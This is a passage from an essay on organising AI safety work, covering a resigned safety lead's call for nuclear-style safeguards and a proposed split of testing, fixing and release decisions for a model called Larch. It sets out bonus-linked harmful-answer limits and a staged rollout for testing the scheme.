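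David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, doubts that rules are enough. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He argued that OpenAI's method of finding problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

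Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports that came with major launches, so the launch schedule set the pace of his work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Launch deadlines can put pressure on safety staff even if their bonuses don't depend on launches, and separate pay would not have given Robinson's team more time.

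He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and that a big part of the answer was "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company. He didn't propose how to divide KPIs, but his view challenges schemes that rely on executives to restrain themselves. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, so a failed test could still stop a launch after the merger, at least once.

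### Too far away to be heard

The usual objection to a separate safety team is that it hears about problems late and has little influence when it does. NASA's experience supports this objection as well as the case for independence. Its safety staff lost arguments partly because the shuttle programme had the data and the specialists. Changing only who paid the safety staff would have left them just as uninformed.

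Testers can also work closely with the post-training group while their funding and performance reviews come from outside it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar arrangement at some companies, where assessors and developers work together to watch for early signs of a jump in ability during training. A few companies have begun building dashboards that show these signs in real time. The more thorough tests of dangerous abilities can take a couple of weeks, and longer if they turn up something odd, so assessors who first see a model three weeks before launch have almost no time to deal with an unexpected result.

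Testers who work closely with a model's developers become reluctant to block its launch. Risk staff in JPMorgan's investment unit worked close to the traders and didn't stop them. Rotating the testers helps a little, but loses some of what each has learned about a particular model.

Ignored safety findings are a harder problem than late ones. A team can discover the 4% in good time and still find that nobody wants to spend six weeks on it. The shared part of the arrangement has to address this by giving the capability lead something to lose, such as a safety KPI. An independent tester makes that KPI harder to fake, and the KPI gives the lead a reason to respond to the tester.

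### A proposed arrangement for Larch

The proposal below combines parts that have some support elsewhere, but no AI company is publicly known to use all of it. It would apply to Larch's successor from the start of training, because three weeks before a launch is too late to change what people have been working towards.

| Job | Who does it | What their pay depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Testers who report to a risk committee of the board | Salary, with promotion based on the quality of their tests and never on launches |
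| Fixing | About a dozen people from both teams, with the head of post-training as accountable owner | A fifth of the bonus depends on harmful answers and needless refusals |
| Deciding on release | One named executive, who can ship only a model within the limit | Nothing tied to the launch date |
| Waiving the limit | The risk committee, in writing | No bonus |
| Searching for new dangers | A separate group of safety researchers | Salary |

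The dozen fixers have the most control over the harmful-answer rate. They share responsibility for it, but each has a separate written list of tasks. Filter builders get a smaller commission than the others if the test overstates the filters' effect, which follows from Corts's model.

The limit stays at 2% harmful answers, and the fixers receive none of the safety part of their bonus if the model exceeds it. Below 2%, the payment rises steadily to the full amount at 1%, provided that the model needlessly refuses no more than 4% of harmless requests. An engineer with a $20,000 bonus, $4,000 of it for safety, would earn half of the safety part if the model's rate were 1.5%. The company pays half of the safety part at launch and the rest a year later, unless outside testers have found that the real rate was above 2%.

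A larger test makes this fairer. The testers could use 10,000 secret requests and require a measured rate of 1.8% or less, to allow for chance. If the grading is accurate, a model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2.2% would pass less than 1% of the time. With only 1,000 requests, those chances would be about 82% and 23%, respectively.

Two testers would sit with the post-training group and move to another group every six months. They would tell the head of post-training about any problem the day they find it, and file the same report with the testing group so that nobody can hide the problem.

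If the model still misses the limit shortly before launch, the release executive can delay the launch or ask the committee for a waiver. The waiver names the person who requested it, gives the reasons, and is sent to everyone who worked on the model. The head of post-training is accountable for missing the limit, but the executive and the committee are accountable for any harm caused by releasing the model anyway. The other fixers automatically lose part of a bonus and face no further penalty.

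The KPI excludes whether a model would help with biological weapons or other rare catastrophes. The model has to pass a separate gate for these risks, and nobody earns a bonus when it passes.

The weakest part is probably the board committee. Its members may know too little to challenge an executive, and they may not want to if the company's founders control the board. Testers also often own shares. A tester with $1 million in stock would lose $50,000 if news of a delay cut the share price by 5%, which is far more than any bonus in the table. The company could pay its testers more in cash and have them sell old shares on a fixed schedule. Outsiders could also regrade a random sample of the test answers, since the fixers will complain about the grading and will sometimes be right.

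### Testing it in stages

A company that introduces this division of safety ownership in every group at once will struggle to tell whether it worked, because better training methods could lower the harmful-answer rate in the same year. A large developer with a dozen groups, each tuning a different model or product such as coding, voice or customer service, could instead randomly choose six to start in January and have the other six start in July.

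The testers would measure all 12 groups with the same secret requests, beginning the previous autumn. Outsiders would grade the answers without knowing which groups had started the arrangement. In June the company would compare the half that had started with the half that had not. The effect of any new training method that both halves adopted would cancel out. If the arrangement works, the late starters should catch up from July, as the bakery chain's other shops did once they got the bonus.

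With so few groups, the test could detect only a large effect. If harmful-answer rates normally vary between groups with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average rate in the first six groups would have to fall by about 1.8 points for the company to have an 80% chance of noticing. Using the autumn measurements would reduce that to about 1.1 points if their correlation with the June results is 0.8. The test should then detect an improvement from 4% to 2.5%, but could easily miss one from 4% to 3.5%.

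The groups would also influence each other. They may all start from the same pretrained model, and engineers will share good fixes with friends in the other half. This makes the arrangement look less effective than it is. The company might reduce the problem by putting groups that work closely together in the same half, but it would then have fewer independent units to compare.

Besides the harmful-answer rate, the company should track needless refusals, capability scores, launch delays and the time from finding a problem to fixing it. It should watch especially closely for serious problems that outsiders find first. If these become more common in the first six groups while the measured rate falls, people have probably learned to satisfy the test. Staff reports of possible problems are also worth counting, because a drop could mean that a bonus is discouraging people from reporting them.

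The company should write down in advance which results would make it drop the KPI, and give the document to someone outside the research department, because an executive who has spent a year promoting a new bonus scheme is likely to find something encouraging in almost any results.
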